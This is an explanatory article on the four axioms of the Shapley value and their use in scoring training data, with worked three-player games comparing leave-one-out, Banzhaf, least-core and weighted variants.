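# The four axioms of the Shapley value, and what follows from dropping efficiency or linearity

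## Cooperative games and training data as players

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can gain by acting together. Since 2019, machine-learning researchers have also used it to score training data, treating each training example as a player and the trained model's performance as what the players achieve. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, called axioms, and much of the argument over its use on data is about which of the four a score for data should satisfy.

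### Games and values

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every coalition, meaning every subset of N. The set N itself is called the grand coalition. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is what its members achieve without help from anyone outside it. The empty coalition has worth 0. Since n players form 2ⁿ coalitions, a three-player game is a list of eight numbers.

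Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives an example in which each player owns one glove, either right or left. A pair sells for a dollar and an unpaired glove sells for nothing, so v(S) is the number of pairs in S. If one player has a right glove and two have left gloves, together they can make one dollar, and the question is how to split it.

A value is a rule that answers this question for every game by giving each player a number. Different values give different answers. In a competitive market, the price of the oversupplied left gloves would fall to zero and the owner of the right glove would keep the whole dollar. The Shapley value gives the right glove's owner two thirds of a dollar and each of the others a sixth. Shapley describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

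According to Shapley, a single number v(S) makes sense only if the players measure their gains on the same scale and can transfer them freely to one another, as they can with money. This condition matters little when the scores are used only to rank the players, but it matters more when someone wants to pay them, as some people who apply the method to data do.

### How a training set becomes a game

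A training set defines a game once the examples, the learning algorithm and the performance measure are fixed. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, define v(S) as the score, on separate test data, of a model trained only on the examples in S. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, write this as acc(A(S)), where A is the learning algorithm and acc is the accuracy of the model it returns. In this setting, v is called the utility function.

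A model with no training data can still guess, and on a task with two equally common classes it will be right about half the time. The worth of the empty coalition must be 0, so v(S) is the gain in accuracy over guessing.

The players in such a game don't make choices or have preferences; the term comes from economics. A player can also be more than a single example. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, take whole datasets with different owners as the players, and treat the scoring of single examples as the special case in which every owner holds just one. Whatever the players are, their scores apply only to that particular game. Changing the algorithm or the test changes the function v, and an example that scored high may then score low.

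Data attribution means scoring training examples by their effect on a model. Researchers call it data valuation when they intend the score to measure an example's worth.

### Marginal contributions

Nearly every score is built from marginal contributions. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that lacks i is v(S with i) − v(S), the value i adds by joining. It depends on which players are already in S.

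The same example can add different amounts to different coalitions, and near-duplicates show this most clearly. Let a and b be two almost identical photographs of the same dog, and suppose that training on either one, or on both, raises a model's accuracy by 12 points. Then b adds 12 points to the empty coalition and 0 to the coalition containing only a. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse the general case, in which the data fall into groups of interchangeable examples and the model incurs a fixed penalty for each group missing from its training data. The first example added from a group removes that group's entire penalty, and later ones add nothing.

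The same dependence can be stated exactly for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test item the label of the closest training example. AIhub's *What is my data worth* (2020) sets v(S) to 1 if that label is correct and 0 if it is not. An example with the right label then adds 1 to a coalition whose closest member is further away and has the wrong label. It adds 0 to any coalition that contains a closer example.

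In neural networks the effect is a matter of degree. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They trained 1,000 copies of a small language model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, each on a random selection of about half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 formed 100 families, each with an original and four copies in which one word or word fragment of the answer had changed. For every record, they compared the average prediction error on that record between models that had trained on it and models that had not. The difference is the record's average marginal contribution, with performance on the record itself as the utility. It was 1.410 for the unique records and 0.495 for those with near-duplicates.

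A record can have a low figure here even though the models learned much of its content, because its copies had already supplied most of the same information. When Meeus and colleagues prompted the models with the questions, the output matched the true answers much more closely for the duplicated records (0.363 on a standard measure of overlap, against 0.070). The team also found natural cases in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. For one image, another image in the set had practically the same effect on the model's prediction as the image itself (0.6681 against 0.6680), and the two looked alike.

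### Game A

A game with three examples is small enough to work through by hand. In Game A the worth of each coalition is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on one half of a test set. Writing v(12) for the worth of the coalition of players 1 and 2, and so on, the game is:

- v(1) = 12, v(2) = 12, v(3) = 6
- v(12) = 30, v(13) = 18, v(23) = 18
- v(123) = 24

Suppose guessing is 50 per cent accurate, a model trained on example 1 alone reaches 62 per cent, and a model trained on examples 1 and 2 reaches 80 per cent. Examples 1 and 2 complement each other, since together they are worth 30 points, more than the 24 that their separate worths add up to. Example 3 is of poorer quality. It adds 6 points to the empty coalition, to example 1 alone and to example 2 alone, but it lowers accuracy from 80 per cent to 74 per cent when added to both. It might be a blurred or doubtfully labelled photograph,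 which is better than no data but makes a good small training set worse.

The average marginal contribution r_k(i) is the mean of what player i adds to each coalition of size k that lacks i. For instance, example 1 adds 18 to example 2 and 12 to example 3, so r₁(1) = 15.

| Player | r₀: joining nobody | r₁: joining one other | r₂: joining both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
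| 3 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

In *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024), Covert, Ji and colleagues estimated such rows for real data. For each of 1,000 film reviews, they sampled 1,000 marginal contributions at each of ten training-set sizes between 100 and 1,000. Each review's average contribution shrank with training-set size k roughly as c/k^α, where c and α differ between reviews. Because some reviews' contributions shrink faster than others', the most useful review at one size is not the most useful at another.

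The difference matters when choosing which data to add. Covert and colleagues started from 100 CIFAR-10 images and added 20 more. Accuracy rose by 3.28 points when they chose the images expected to help most at size 100, and by 1.99 points when they chose those expected to help most at size 1,000. Starting from 1,000 images, the same two methods gained 0.05 and 0.17 points, respectively. Any rule that reduces a row of the table to one score has to assign a weight to each size.

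Example 3's change of sign in Game A is less typical. Covert and colleagues often saw one example help some training sets and harm others of the same size, but under their formula an example's average effect keeps the same sign at every size. Extra data can still do harm, especially when they come from a different source. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) considers a hospital that has used all its own patient records and could add those of any of 11 other hospitals. None of the 11 is guaranteed to improve the model for the first hospital's patients.

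### Leave-one-out, a first score

The crudest way to score the players is leave-one-out, which removes each player in turn from the grand coalition and measures the drop in value. The score of player i is v(N) − v(N without i), shown in the last column of the table. In Game A, the scores are 6, 6 and −6.

Leave-one-out scores are easy to understand and need only n + 1 trained models, whereas computing the value of every subset of the data needs 2ⁿ. In practice they need more than n + 1, because two training runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the effect of one example is usually smaller than that difference. Wang and Jia computed leave-one-out scores for CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

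*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that removing a single training example shifts a small network's average output by an amount that depends on the example, but that detecting this takes a very large number of runs. To measure the effect of just 50 text sequences, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 51 models for each of 50 seeds, 2,550 in all.

Leave-one-out's other weakness, which more computing would not fix, is that it considers only one coalition for each player. Example 3 in Game A helps three of the four coalitions it can join, but it scores −6 because leave-one-out counts only the fourth. The result is worse with near-duplicates. Removing either photograph of the dog makes no difference while the other remains, so both score 0, although removing both would lose 12 points. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that leave-one-out removes only the information unique to an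 example, since any information it shares with others stays in the training set. In the model of Bai and Zhi, every example in a group of two or more scores exactly 0 under leave-one-out, while the Shapley value splits the credit for the group equally among its members.

### Game B

Game B uses the same three training examples and the other half of the test set. A coalition is worth 12 if it contains both 1 and 3, and 0 otherwise, so v(13) = v(123) = 12. This is a glove game in which player 1 has the right glove, player 3 has the left, and player 2 has none. It might arise if a model can classify the test items in this half only after seeing one relevant example of each class, and 1 and 3 are the only relevant examples.

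Leave-one-out gives the three examples scores of 12, 0 and 12 here. These add up to 24, twice the 12 points the examples achieve together. In Game A the scores added up to 6, a quarter of that game's total of 24 points.

If the halves are the same size, the gain on the whole test set is the average of the gains on the two halves. The grand coalition gains (24 + 12)/2 = 18 points, and the leave-one-out scores for the whole test set are 9, 3 and 3. Example 3, which looked harmful on the first half, scores the same as example 2 on the whole set. A user who dropped it based on Game A alone would lose 3 points overall.

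### The Shapley value comes to machine learning

Two groups proposed scoring training data with the Shapley value in early 2019. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, needed a way to divide money among patients. They were building a data market with a large American hospital, in which patients would submit part of their medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them. Ghorbani and Zou called their version Data Shapley. Others had already used the Shapley value to price personal data, but with simple formulas for what the data were worth. The two groups instead took v(S) from a trained model. This made the game realistic but required a great deal of computation, so much of both papers covers approximations. The idea spread fast, particularly in healthcare, according to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*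 (2024).

One of the first uses of Shapley scores for training data was finding wrong labels. Ghorbani and Zou mislabeled some of the examples in three datasets, including 600 of the 3,000 emails in a spam filter's training set, and then inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards. They found the wrong labels soonest with Shapley scores in all three datasets. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well on one dataset and about as well as random inspection on the other two.

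The same scores can help select data. For a skin-lesion classifier, Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 images through a web search and scored them by their effect on accuracy for images taken by specialists. They discarded the images with negative scores and weighted the rest in proportion to their scores. Accuracy on other specialist images rose from 29.6 to 37.8 per cent. Bai and Zhi point out that keeping only the highest-scoring images is riskier, because several may be near-duplicates.

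Payment is the use of data values closest to Shapley's own subject. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) describes the problem this way: a buyer offers a fixed sum to train a model, and the sum must be divided among the data points. Ghorbani and Zou were more cautious, writing that they did not propose paying people exactly by their scores, because the scores leave out factors such as privacy.

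Both groups chose the Shapley value for its axioms. Ghorbani and Zou rejected leave-one-out because, they wrote, it fails the conditions for an equitable valuation. Yet it meets all three conditions they listed: an example that never changes performance gets a score of 0, two examples that always add the same amount get equal scores, and an example's scores on separate tests add up to its score on the combined test. Leave-one-out fails a fourth condition, which Jia and colleagues included in their list, that the scores sum to v(N). The leave-one-out scores don't meet this condition in Game A or Game B.

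## The four axioms and why only the Shapley value satisfies all of them

The efficiency axiom requires the scores to sum to v(N), a condition that leave-one-out fails. The other three axioms are symmetry, linearity and the dummy player axiom, which has a weaker form called the null player axiom. Each axiom is a condition on a rule, which is a function φ that takes any game v and gives each player i a number φᵢ(v). The axioms are requirements that people may accept or reject, not self-evident truths.

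### Efficiency

Efficiency requires the players' values to sum to the worth of the grand coalition:

φ₁(v) + φ₂(v) + … + φₙ(v) = v(N)

In a training set, this means that the scores add up to exactly the model's gain in accuracy over guessing. Leave-one-out scores add up to too little in Game A and too much in Game B.

The equation assumes that the empty coalition, ∅, has worth 0. If it doesn't, the right-hand side must be v(N) − v(∅). For example, if Game A used raw accuracies, with 50 for the untrained model and 74 for the model trained on all three examples, the scores should still sum to 24. Requiring scores to sum to v(N), here 74, would conflict with the null player axiom. If every model had an accuracy of 50, trained or not, no example would make any difference, so each would have to score 0 and the scores could not sum to 50.

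### Symmetry

Two players i and j are interchangeable if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither of them. Symmetry requires φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) for every such pair. Examples 1 and 2 are interchangeable in Game A, as are examples 1 and 3 in Game B.

Exact duplicates in a training set are interchangeable too, provided the learning algorithm ignores the order of the data. A rule violates symmetry if it gives all the credit to whichever copy comes first in the file. One copy of the dog photograph would then score 12 and the other 0, and if two people had supplied them, only one would earn anything.

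Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, states the axiom differently, requiring that if players exchange labels, their values are exchanged in the same way. This version implies the other because exchanging the labels of two interchangeable players leaves the game unchanged.

### Null players and dummy players

A null player i adds nothing to any coalition, so v(S with i) = v(S) for every S that lacks i. The null player axiom requires φᵢ(v) = 0. Example 2 is a null player in Game B. Splitting that game's 12 points equally would give it 4, which violates the axiom. If contributors were paid according to their scores, an equal split would let anyone earn a share by contributing irrelevant files.

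A dummy player adds the same amount c to every coalition it joins, and the dummy player axiom requires φᵢ(v) = c. Suppose a training set contains a single photograph of a rare bird. Including it raises the model's test accuracy by 2 percentage points, whatever else is in the training set, so its score should be 2.

The null player axiom is the case c = 0, and on its own it is weaker. A rule that doubled every Shapley value would still give null players 0 and satisfy symmetry and linearity, but it would give the bird photograph a score of 4 instead of 2.

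The null player and dummy player axioms are equivalent when efficiency and linearity both hold. The game is the sum of two parts, one worth c whenever the dummy player is present and one containing everything else. The dummy player is a null player in the second part and gets 0 there. In the first part everyone else is a null player, so efficiency gives the dummy player all of c. By linearity, the dummy player's payoff in the whole game is the sum of these, which is c. The list of four can therefore include either axiom, and the choice matters only for rules that are not efficient.

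### Linearity

For any games v and w on the same players, and any numbers a and b, linearity requires

φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w)

Additivity is the special case a = b = 1. For training data, linearity means that an example's score on a whole test set is the average of its scores on the parts of that set, weighted by the size of each part.

Linearity is easy to break by accident, for example by raising every negative leave-one-out score to 0. Example 3 then scores 0 on the first half of the test set and 12 on the second, an average of 6, but it scores 3 on the whole set.

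Narahari explains linearity with a cricket match in which one game describes the team's prospects if it wins the toss and another describes them if it loses. Under linearity, a player's value before the toss is the average of the two values after it, weighted by the probabilities of winning and losing the toss. A supplier of training data is in a similar position if it doesn't yet know which of two tests a buyer will use.

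### The formula in two forms

The Shapley value of a player is the average of what the player adds when the players arrive one at a time in random order. With n players there are n! orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. If P is the set of players who arrive before i, then

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of v(P with i) − v(P)

Game A has six orders:

| Order of arrival | Example 1 adds | Example 2 adds | Example 3 adds |
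|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 11 | 11 | 2 |

Example 3, which scored −6 under leave-one-out, has a Shapley value of 2. It does harm only when it is added last, which happens in two of the six orders.

The other form of the formula groups the same contributions by coalition size. In a random order, player i is equally likely to find 0, 1, 2 or any other number of players up to n − 1 already there, and all coalitions of a given size are equally likely. The Shapley value is therefore the plain average of the average marginal contributions:

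φᵢ(v) = (1/n) × (r₀(i) + r₁(i) + … + rₙ₋₁(i))

The Shapley value in Game A is (12 + 15 + 6)/3 = 11 for example 1 and (6 + 6 − 6)/3 = 2 for example 3. Each coalition size gets equal weight, so a coalition gets less weight when more coalitions share its size. With n players, a coalition of size k has weight k!(n − k − 1)!/n!. A worked exercise in the textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* gives the weights for three players as 2/6 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single players and 2/6 for the pair. Averaging by size also takes less computation than averaging over arrival orders, because ten examples can arrive in 3,628,800 orders but form only 1,024 coalitions.

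In Game B, example 1 adds 12 points if example 3 is already there and nothing otherwise. Example 3 comes before example 1 in half of the orders, so example 1 has a value of 6. Example 3 also gets 6, and example 2 gets 0. The game on the whole test set is the average of the two games, and its Shapley values are 8.5, 5.5 and 4. They sum to 18, the gain of the grand coalition.

Arrival orders also explain the figures in Shapley's glove game. The owner of the only right glove adds a dollar unless they arrive first, so they get two thirds of a dollar. Each owner of a left glove adds a dollar only when they arrive second, just after the owner of the right glove. This happens in one order out of six, so they get one sixth. The disadvantage of owning the more plentiful kind of glove shrinks as the market grows. For 2,000,001 gloves, with one more right glove than left, Narahari gives values of 0.499557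 for each right glove and 0.500443 for each left glove.

A wrong baseline distorts these averages. Suppose someone enters raw accuracies for all the trained models in Game A but leaves the empty coalition at 0. Whichever example arrives first then gets credit for the 50 points that come from guessing. Each example comes first in a third of the orders, so all three values rise by 16⅔, to 27⅔, 27⅔ and 18⅔. The ranking is unchanged, but a harmful example could have a positive score.

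### The formula satisfies the axioms

All four axioms follow from the arrival-order form. In any one order, each player's contribution starts from the worth that the previous players reached, so the contributions add up to v(N). Every row of the table therefore sums to 24, and so do the averages, as efficiency requires.

Symmetry holds because each order can be paired with the one in which i and j exchange places. If the two players are interchangeable, i adds in one order exactly what j adds in the other, so their averages are equal. A dummy player adds the same amount c in every order, so its average is c. Linearity holds because each contribution is a difference between two worths. Multiplying a game by a number therefore multiplies every contribution and their average by that number, and adding two games adds each player's contributions and averages.

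### Why no other rule does

The proof that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying all four axioms starts with very simple games, in which the axioms determine each player's payoff, and then builds every other game from them. Narahari gives the full proof for a slightly different list of axioms.

The simple games are unanimity games. For a non-empty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T gives a worth of 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other. If the players are training examples, u_T would describe a test item that the model gets right only after training on every example in T. Game B is 12 times the unanimity game of examples 1 and 3.

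Now let φ be any rule that satisfies the null player axiom, symmetry, efficiency and linearity, and apply it to the game c × u_T, where c is any number:

- Players outside T add nothing to any coalition. By the null player axiom, they get 0.
- Any two members of T are interchangeable, since a coalition that lacks both is worth 0 and stays at 0 when either one joins. By symmetry, all members of T get the same.
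- The grand coalition is worth c. By efficiency, the values sum to c, so each member of T gets c/|T|, where |T| is the number of players in T.

The next step is pure algebra and uses no axiom. Every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games, in exactly one way. The multiples are the game's Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend d_T is the part of v(T) that no smaller coalition inside T accounts for. Start with single players, whose dividends are their own worths. The dividend of a pair is its worth minus the dividends of its two members. In general, d_T is v(T) minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within T. Each step leaves only one possible number, so the dividends are unique. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, gives them in a single formula:

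d_T = the sum, over all coalitions R inside T, of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(R)

Linearity completes the proof. Since v is the sum of the games d_T × u_T, the value of player i in v must be the sum of i's values in those games:

φᵢ(v) = the sum of d_T/|T| over all coalitions T that contain i

This expression is the same for every rule φ that satisfies the axioms, so at most one rule can satisfy them. The Shapley value does, so it is that rule. The last step needs only additivity, because the three bullet points already cover every multiple c.

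Without efficiency, the argument stops at the third bullet point. The members of T would have to get equal amounts, but those amounts would be undetermined. The three conditions Ghorbani and Zou listed for an equitable valuation therefore do not single out the Shapley value.

### Game A as a sum of dividends

Game A has seven dividends. For instance, examples 1 and 2 are worth 30 together and 12 each on their own, so the pair's dividend is 30 − 12 − 12 = 6.

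| Coalition | Worth | Dividend | Share of 1 | Share of 2 | Share of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 30 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 24 | −12 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | | 24 | 11 | 11 | 2 |

Fried shows that player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions made up of i and some or none of the members of S. For instance, example 3 adds 6 + 0 + 0 − 12 = −6 to the pair of examples 1 and 2.

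The axioms are most open to dispute in how they divide the −12 in the bottom row. The pair is worth 30 and example 3 is worth 6 alone, but all three together are worth only 24. The Shapley value takes 4 points of this shortfall from each example, because all three are interchangeable in the unanimity game of the grand coalition and symmetry requires treating them equally there. It would be natural to assign the whole shortfall to example 3, the blurred photograph, which would give scores of 15, 15 and −6. But the rule uses only the eight worths, not facts about the images such as which one is blurred.

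A negative dividend can also come from redundancy rather than harm. The two photographs of the dog each have a dividend of 12, and their joint dividend is −12 because the pair is worth no more than either one. So each gets 12 − 6 = 6.

Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, derives the same split by imagining facilities that players have to use, each with a cost or benefit that is the same however many players use it. The obvious way to divide it is equally among the users. Dubey reports that high-school students, actors, businessmen and politicians who knew no game theory all gave that answer. He proves that every game can be written as a set of such facilities, and that each player's equal shares always add up to that player's Shapley value. The dog photographs can be treated as one facility with a benefit of 12 and two users.

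This is a good argument for the Shapley value when the facilities correspond to something real, such as a group of near-duplicates. It is weaker for Game A, which needs seven facilities, two of them with negative amounts (−6 for example 3 alone and −12 for all three examples). Few people would have a firm intuition about who should bear negative amounts.

### Which games the axioms have to cover

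The proof determines the scores in Game A by applying the rule to other games, including unanimity games that may never arise from a real training set. Someone with one training set to score might wonder why the rule's behaviour on those games should matter.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proves that the four axioms determine the value of a game v even when they apply only to its subgames and to sums and differences of these. A subgame is v with some players left out. When the players are training examples, the subgames are built from smaller training sets drawn from the same examples, and v already includes the worths of those sets.

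Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes another way to derive the Shapley value, which he found with Andreu Mas-Colell and which uses only a single game and its subgames. The game and each subgame are assigned a number, the potential P, with P = 0 when there are no players. Each player's score is the amount by which P falls when that player leaves. The only requirement is that, in the game and in every subgame, the scores sum to the worth of the full coalition. Exactly one P meets this requirement, and the resulting scores are the Shapley values.

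In Game A, the potentials of the single examples are 12, 12 and 6. For the pair of examples 1 and 2, the requirement 2P − 12 − 12 = 30 gives P = 27. The other two pairs each have P = 18. For all three examples, 3P − 27 − 18 − 18 = 24, so P = 29. Removing example 1 or example 2 lowers P by 11, and removing example 3 lowers it by 2. These drops are the examples' Shapley values, so the Shapley value is a leave-one-out score that uses the potential instead of accuracy.

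However, other rules can also satisfy the axioms when they are applied only to a narrower class of games. *One More Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (2007) considers games in which the worth per player is highest for the grand coalition, and finds that Shapley's original axioms no longer determine a single value there. Splitting v(N) equally, for example, also satisfies them. Equal division normally fails because it gives null players a share, but if a game in this class has a null player, v(N) must be 0. If v(N) were positive, the other players would have a higher worth per head without the null player, and if it were negative, the null player alone would have a higher worth per head, namely 0. An equal split therefore gives everyone 0, as the null player axiom requires for null players. Training sets rarely belong to this class, because the gain per example usually falls as data accumulate.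 In Game A, the gain per example is 15 points for the pair of examples 1 and 2 and 8 points for all three.

### From three axioms to four

Shapley's 1953 paper, reprinted as *A value for n-person games* (2009), has three axioms. In the introduction, Shapley writes that game theory assumes players can evaluate every prospect they face, including "having to play a game". The value was meant to be what a game is worth to a player who hasn't played it yet. Hart also describes it as an advance estimate of a player's expected payoff. Shapley's introduction doesn't mention dividing credit fairly, but Narahari also calls the value a fair way to divide the gains.

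Two of the three axioms were additivity and the version of symmetry with exchanged labels. The third required the values of the players in any carrier T to sum to v(T). A coalition T is a carrier if only its members ever affect v(S), which means that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every coalition S, where S ∩ T is the set of players in both.

This condition implies both efficiency and the null player axiom. The grand coalition is always a carrier, so the values of all the players sum to v(N). If player i is a null player, the other players also form a carrier with the same worth, so their values also sum to v(N) and i's value is 0. In Game B, examples 1 and 3 form a carrier worth 12, as does the whole set, so example 2 gets 0. Conversely, the two axioms together imply the condition. Everyone outside a carrier T is a null player and gets 0, so by efficiency the values of T's members sum to v(N), which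 equals v(T).

Later authors split the carrier condition into efficiency and the null player axiom. Neyman listed these two with symmetry and additivity in 1989, and a year later Hart called the same four "the standard axioms". Hart also reports that H. Peyton Young derived the same value in 1985 without assuming additivity. The names still vary. In the encyclopaedia entry *Shapley value*, Sobolev uses "efficiency" for the whole carrier condition, and Narahari calls null players "dummies".

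An even earlier version, a 1951 working paper, included an axiom that later lists omit. According to Dubey, it stated that the value depends only on v, not on the economic or technical circumstances that produced v. Later authors made this part of the definition of a value. This is a substantial assumption for training data, because a photograph that took a week of fieldwork and a phone snapshot must get the same score if they add the same accuracy to every coalition.

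The four axioms require no more than Shapley's three. His carrier condition combines efficiency with the requirement that null players get 0, so dropping it would remove both. Stating them as separate axioms lets us drop efficiency and still give null players 0.

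## What remains when one axiom is removed

Dropping an axiom admits new rules only if the other three do not imply it. For each of the four axioms, some rule violates it and satisfies the other three, so none is redundant.

### Four rules that each break one axiom

Equal division gives every player v(N)/n. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity but takes no account of what each player adds. All three examples get 8 points in Game A and 4 in Game B, even though example 2 is a null player in Game B.

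Giving each player what it adds when the players arrive in a fixed order breaks only symmetry. The other three axioms hold for any single order, as they do for the average over all orders. If the players in Game A arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, they receive 12, 18 and −6 points. Examples 1 and 2 are interchangeable, but example 2 gets 6 points more because it comes second.

The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions, with equal weight on each. It violates only efficiency. In Game A it gives 12, 12 and 3, a total of 27 points in a game worth 24. Leave-one-out also violates only efficiency.

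The egalitarian least core violates only linearity. Its scores sum to v(N) and minimize the largest amount by which any coalition's value exceeds its members' total score. It breaks ties by choosing the scores with the smallest sum of squares. The scores are 12, 12 and 0 in Game A and 6, 0 and 6 in Game B. On the whole test set, a linear rule would give the average of these scores, 9, 6 and 3, but the egalitarian least core gives 9, 4.5 and 4.5.

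| Rule | Axiom it breaks | Game A | Game B | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | none | 11, 11, 2 | 6, 0, 6 | 8.5, 5.5, 4 |
| Equal division | dummy player | 8, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Fixed order 1, 2, 3 | symmetry | 12, 18, −6 | 0, 0, 12 | 6, 9, 3 |
| Banzhaf value | efficiency | 12, 12, 3 | 6, 0, 6 | 9, 6, 4.5 |
| Egalitarian least core | linearity | 12, 12, 0 | 6, 0, 6 | 9, 4.5, 4.5 |

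The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the egalitarian least core give the same result in Game B but differ in Game A, where the examples partly help and partly hinder one another.

### Weber's scheme

In *Probabilistic values for games* (2009, first published in 1988), Robert Weber traced what each axiom contributes. He considered efficiency a natural requirement when players use a value to divide their joint winnings, v(N), because their shares must add up to that amount. But when each player uses a value to judge separately how well they will do in the game, the judgements need not add up to v(N).

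Linearity makes the value of player i a weighted sum of the worths of all coalitions. The dummy player axiom then restricts the weights. Suppose a coalition T that lacks i is worth 1, T with i is also worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. Player i is a null player and must get 0, so the weights on these two worths must sum to 0. The same holds for every such T, so the value of i is a weighted sum of i's marginal contributions. A player who adds c to every coalition they join must get c, so the weights on the marginal contributions sum to 1.

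Monotonicity rules out negative weights. In the game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise, a player i outside T adds 1 to T and nothing to any other coalition. Player i's value is therefore the weight on T. Since i never lowers a coalition's worth, this weight cannot be negative.

A rule that satisfies linearity, the dummy player axiom and monotonicity therefore has the form

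φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all coalitions S that lack i, of pᵢ(S) × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where the numbers pᵢ(S) are at least 0 and sum to 1 for each player. Weber called such rules probabilistic values, because pᵢ(S) can serve as the probability that i will find S already assembled. Different players may have quite different probabilities.

Adding symmetry gives the semivalues. Under symmetry, pᵢ(S) is the same for every player outside S and doesn't change when an outsider replaces a member of S, so it depends only on the size of S. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) defines semivalues without monotonicity, so weights can be negative. For three players, one rule this allows is r₀ + r₁ − r₂. It gives example 1 a score of 0 + 6 − 12 = −6 in Game B, although example 1 never lowers accuracy there.

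Adding efficiency instead of symmetry gives the random-order values. A random-order value assigns a probability to each order of arrival and gives each player the average of what they add, weighted by those probabilities. In the extreme case, all the probability is on one order, such as the fixed order 1, 2, 3.

Efficiency leads to arrival orders because it constrains the weights on players' contributions. In the sum of all the players' values, v(T) has a plus sign when a member joins the rest of T to complete it, and a minus sign when an outsider joins T. If the values are to sum to v(N) in every game, these terms must cancel for every non-empty coalition T except N, so the total weight on completing T must equal the total weight on extending it. We can then build an arrival order one player at a time, choosing the next player j after T with probability proportional to pⱼ(T).

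The Banzhaf value fails this test. With three examples as players, all its weights are 1/4. The coalition containing only example 1 can be formed in one way, by adding example 1 to the empty coalition, with weight 1/4. But it can be extended in two ways, by adding either of the other examples, with a total weight of 1/2.

Requiring both symmetry and efficiency leaves only the Shapley value. Let qₖ be the weight on joining each coalition of size k. Any of a coalition's k members can be the last to join it, and any of the n − k other players can join next, so efficiency requires k × qₖ₋₁ = (n − k) × qₖ. The n ways of joining the empty coalition have a total weight of 1, so q₀ is 1/n, which determines the other weights. For three players the weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, as in the Shapley value. The weights are positive without assuming monotonicity, so the four axioms don't need to include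 it.

The random-order values can also be characterized without assuming linearity. *Marginalist and Efficient Values for TU Games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999) replaces linearity with the condition that a player's payoff depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency, monotonicity and the null player axiom, this condition gives exactly the random-order values, so additivity follows from these axioms.

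### Dropping symmetry: weighted Shapley values

Shapley himself proposed an unequal version of his value in 1953. Each player i has a positive weight λᵢ, and the members of a coalition divide its Harsanyi dividend in proportion to their weights instead of equally:

φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all coalitions T that contain i, of d_T × λᵢ / (the total weight of T)

If example 3 has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, example 3 bears half of the grand coalition's dividend of −12 in Game A, and the scores become 12, 12 and 0. In Game B, it gets two thirds of the 12 points, and the scores are 4, 0 and 8. A larger weight increases a player's share of losses as well as gains, so it is not always an advantage.

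Weighted Shapley values are random-order values. The last player to arrive is drawn with probability proportional to weight, then the second-to-last is drawn the same way from the remaining players, and so on until the first, so players with large weights tend to arrive late.

Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet extended the idea in 1987 so that some players could have zero weight. They added an ordered partition, which sorts the players into classes (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2022). When a coalition includes players from several classes, only those from the latest class share its dividend. In terms of arrivals, everyone in an earlier class arrives before anyone in a later one.

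Putting examples 1 and 2 in an early class and example 3 in a late one gives 15, 15 and −6 in Game A. This split attributes the whole shortfall to the blurred photograph. The same classes give 0, 0 and 12 in Game B, where example 3 gets all the credit for a gain that also depends on example 1.

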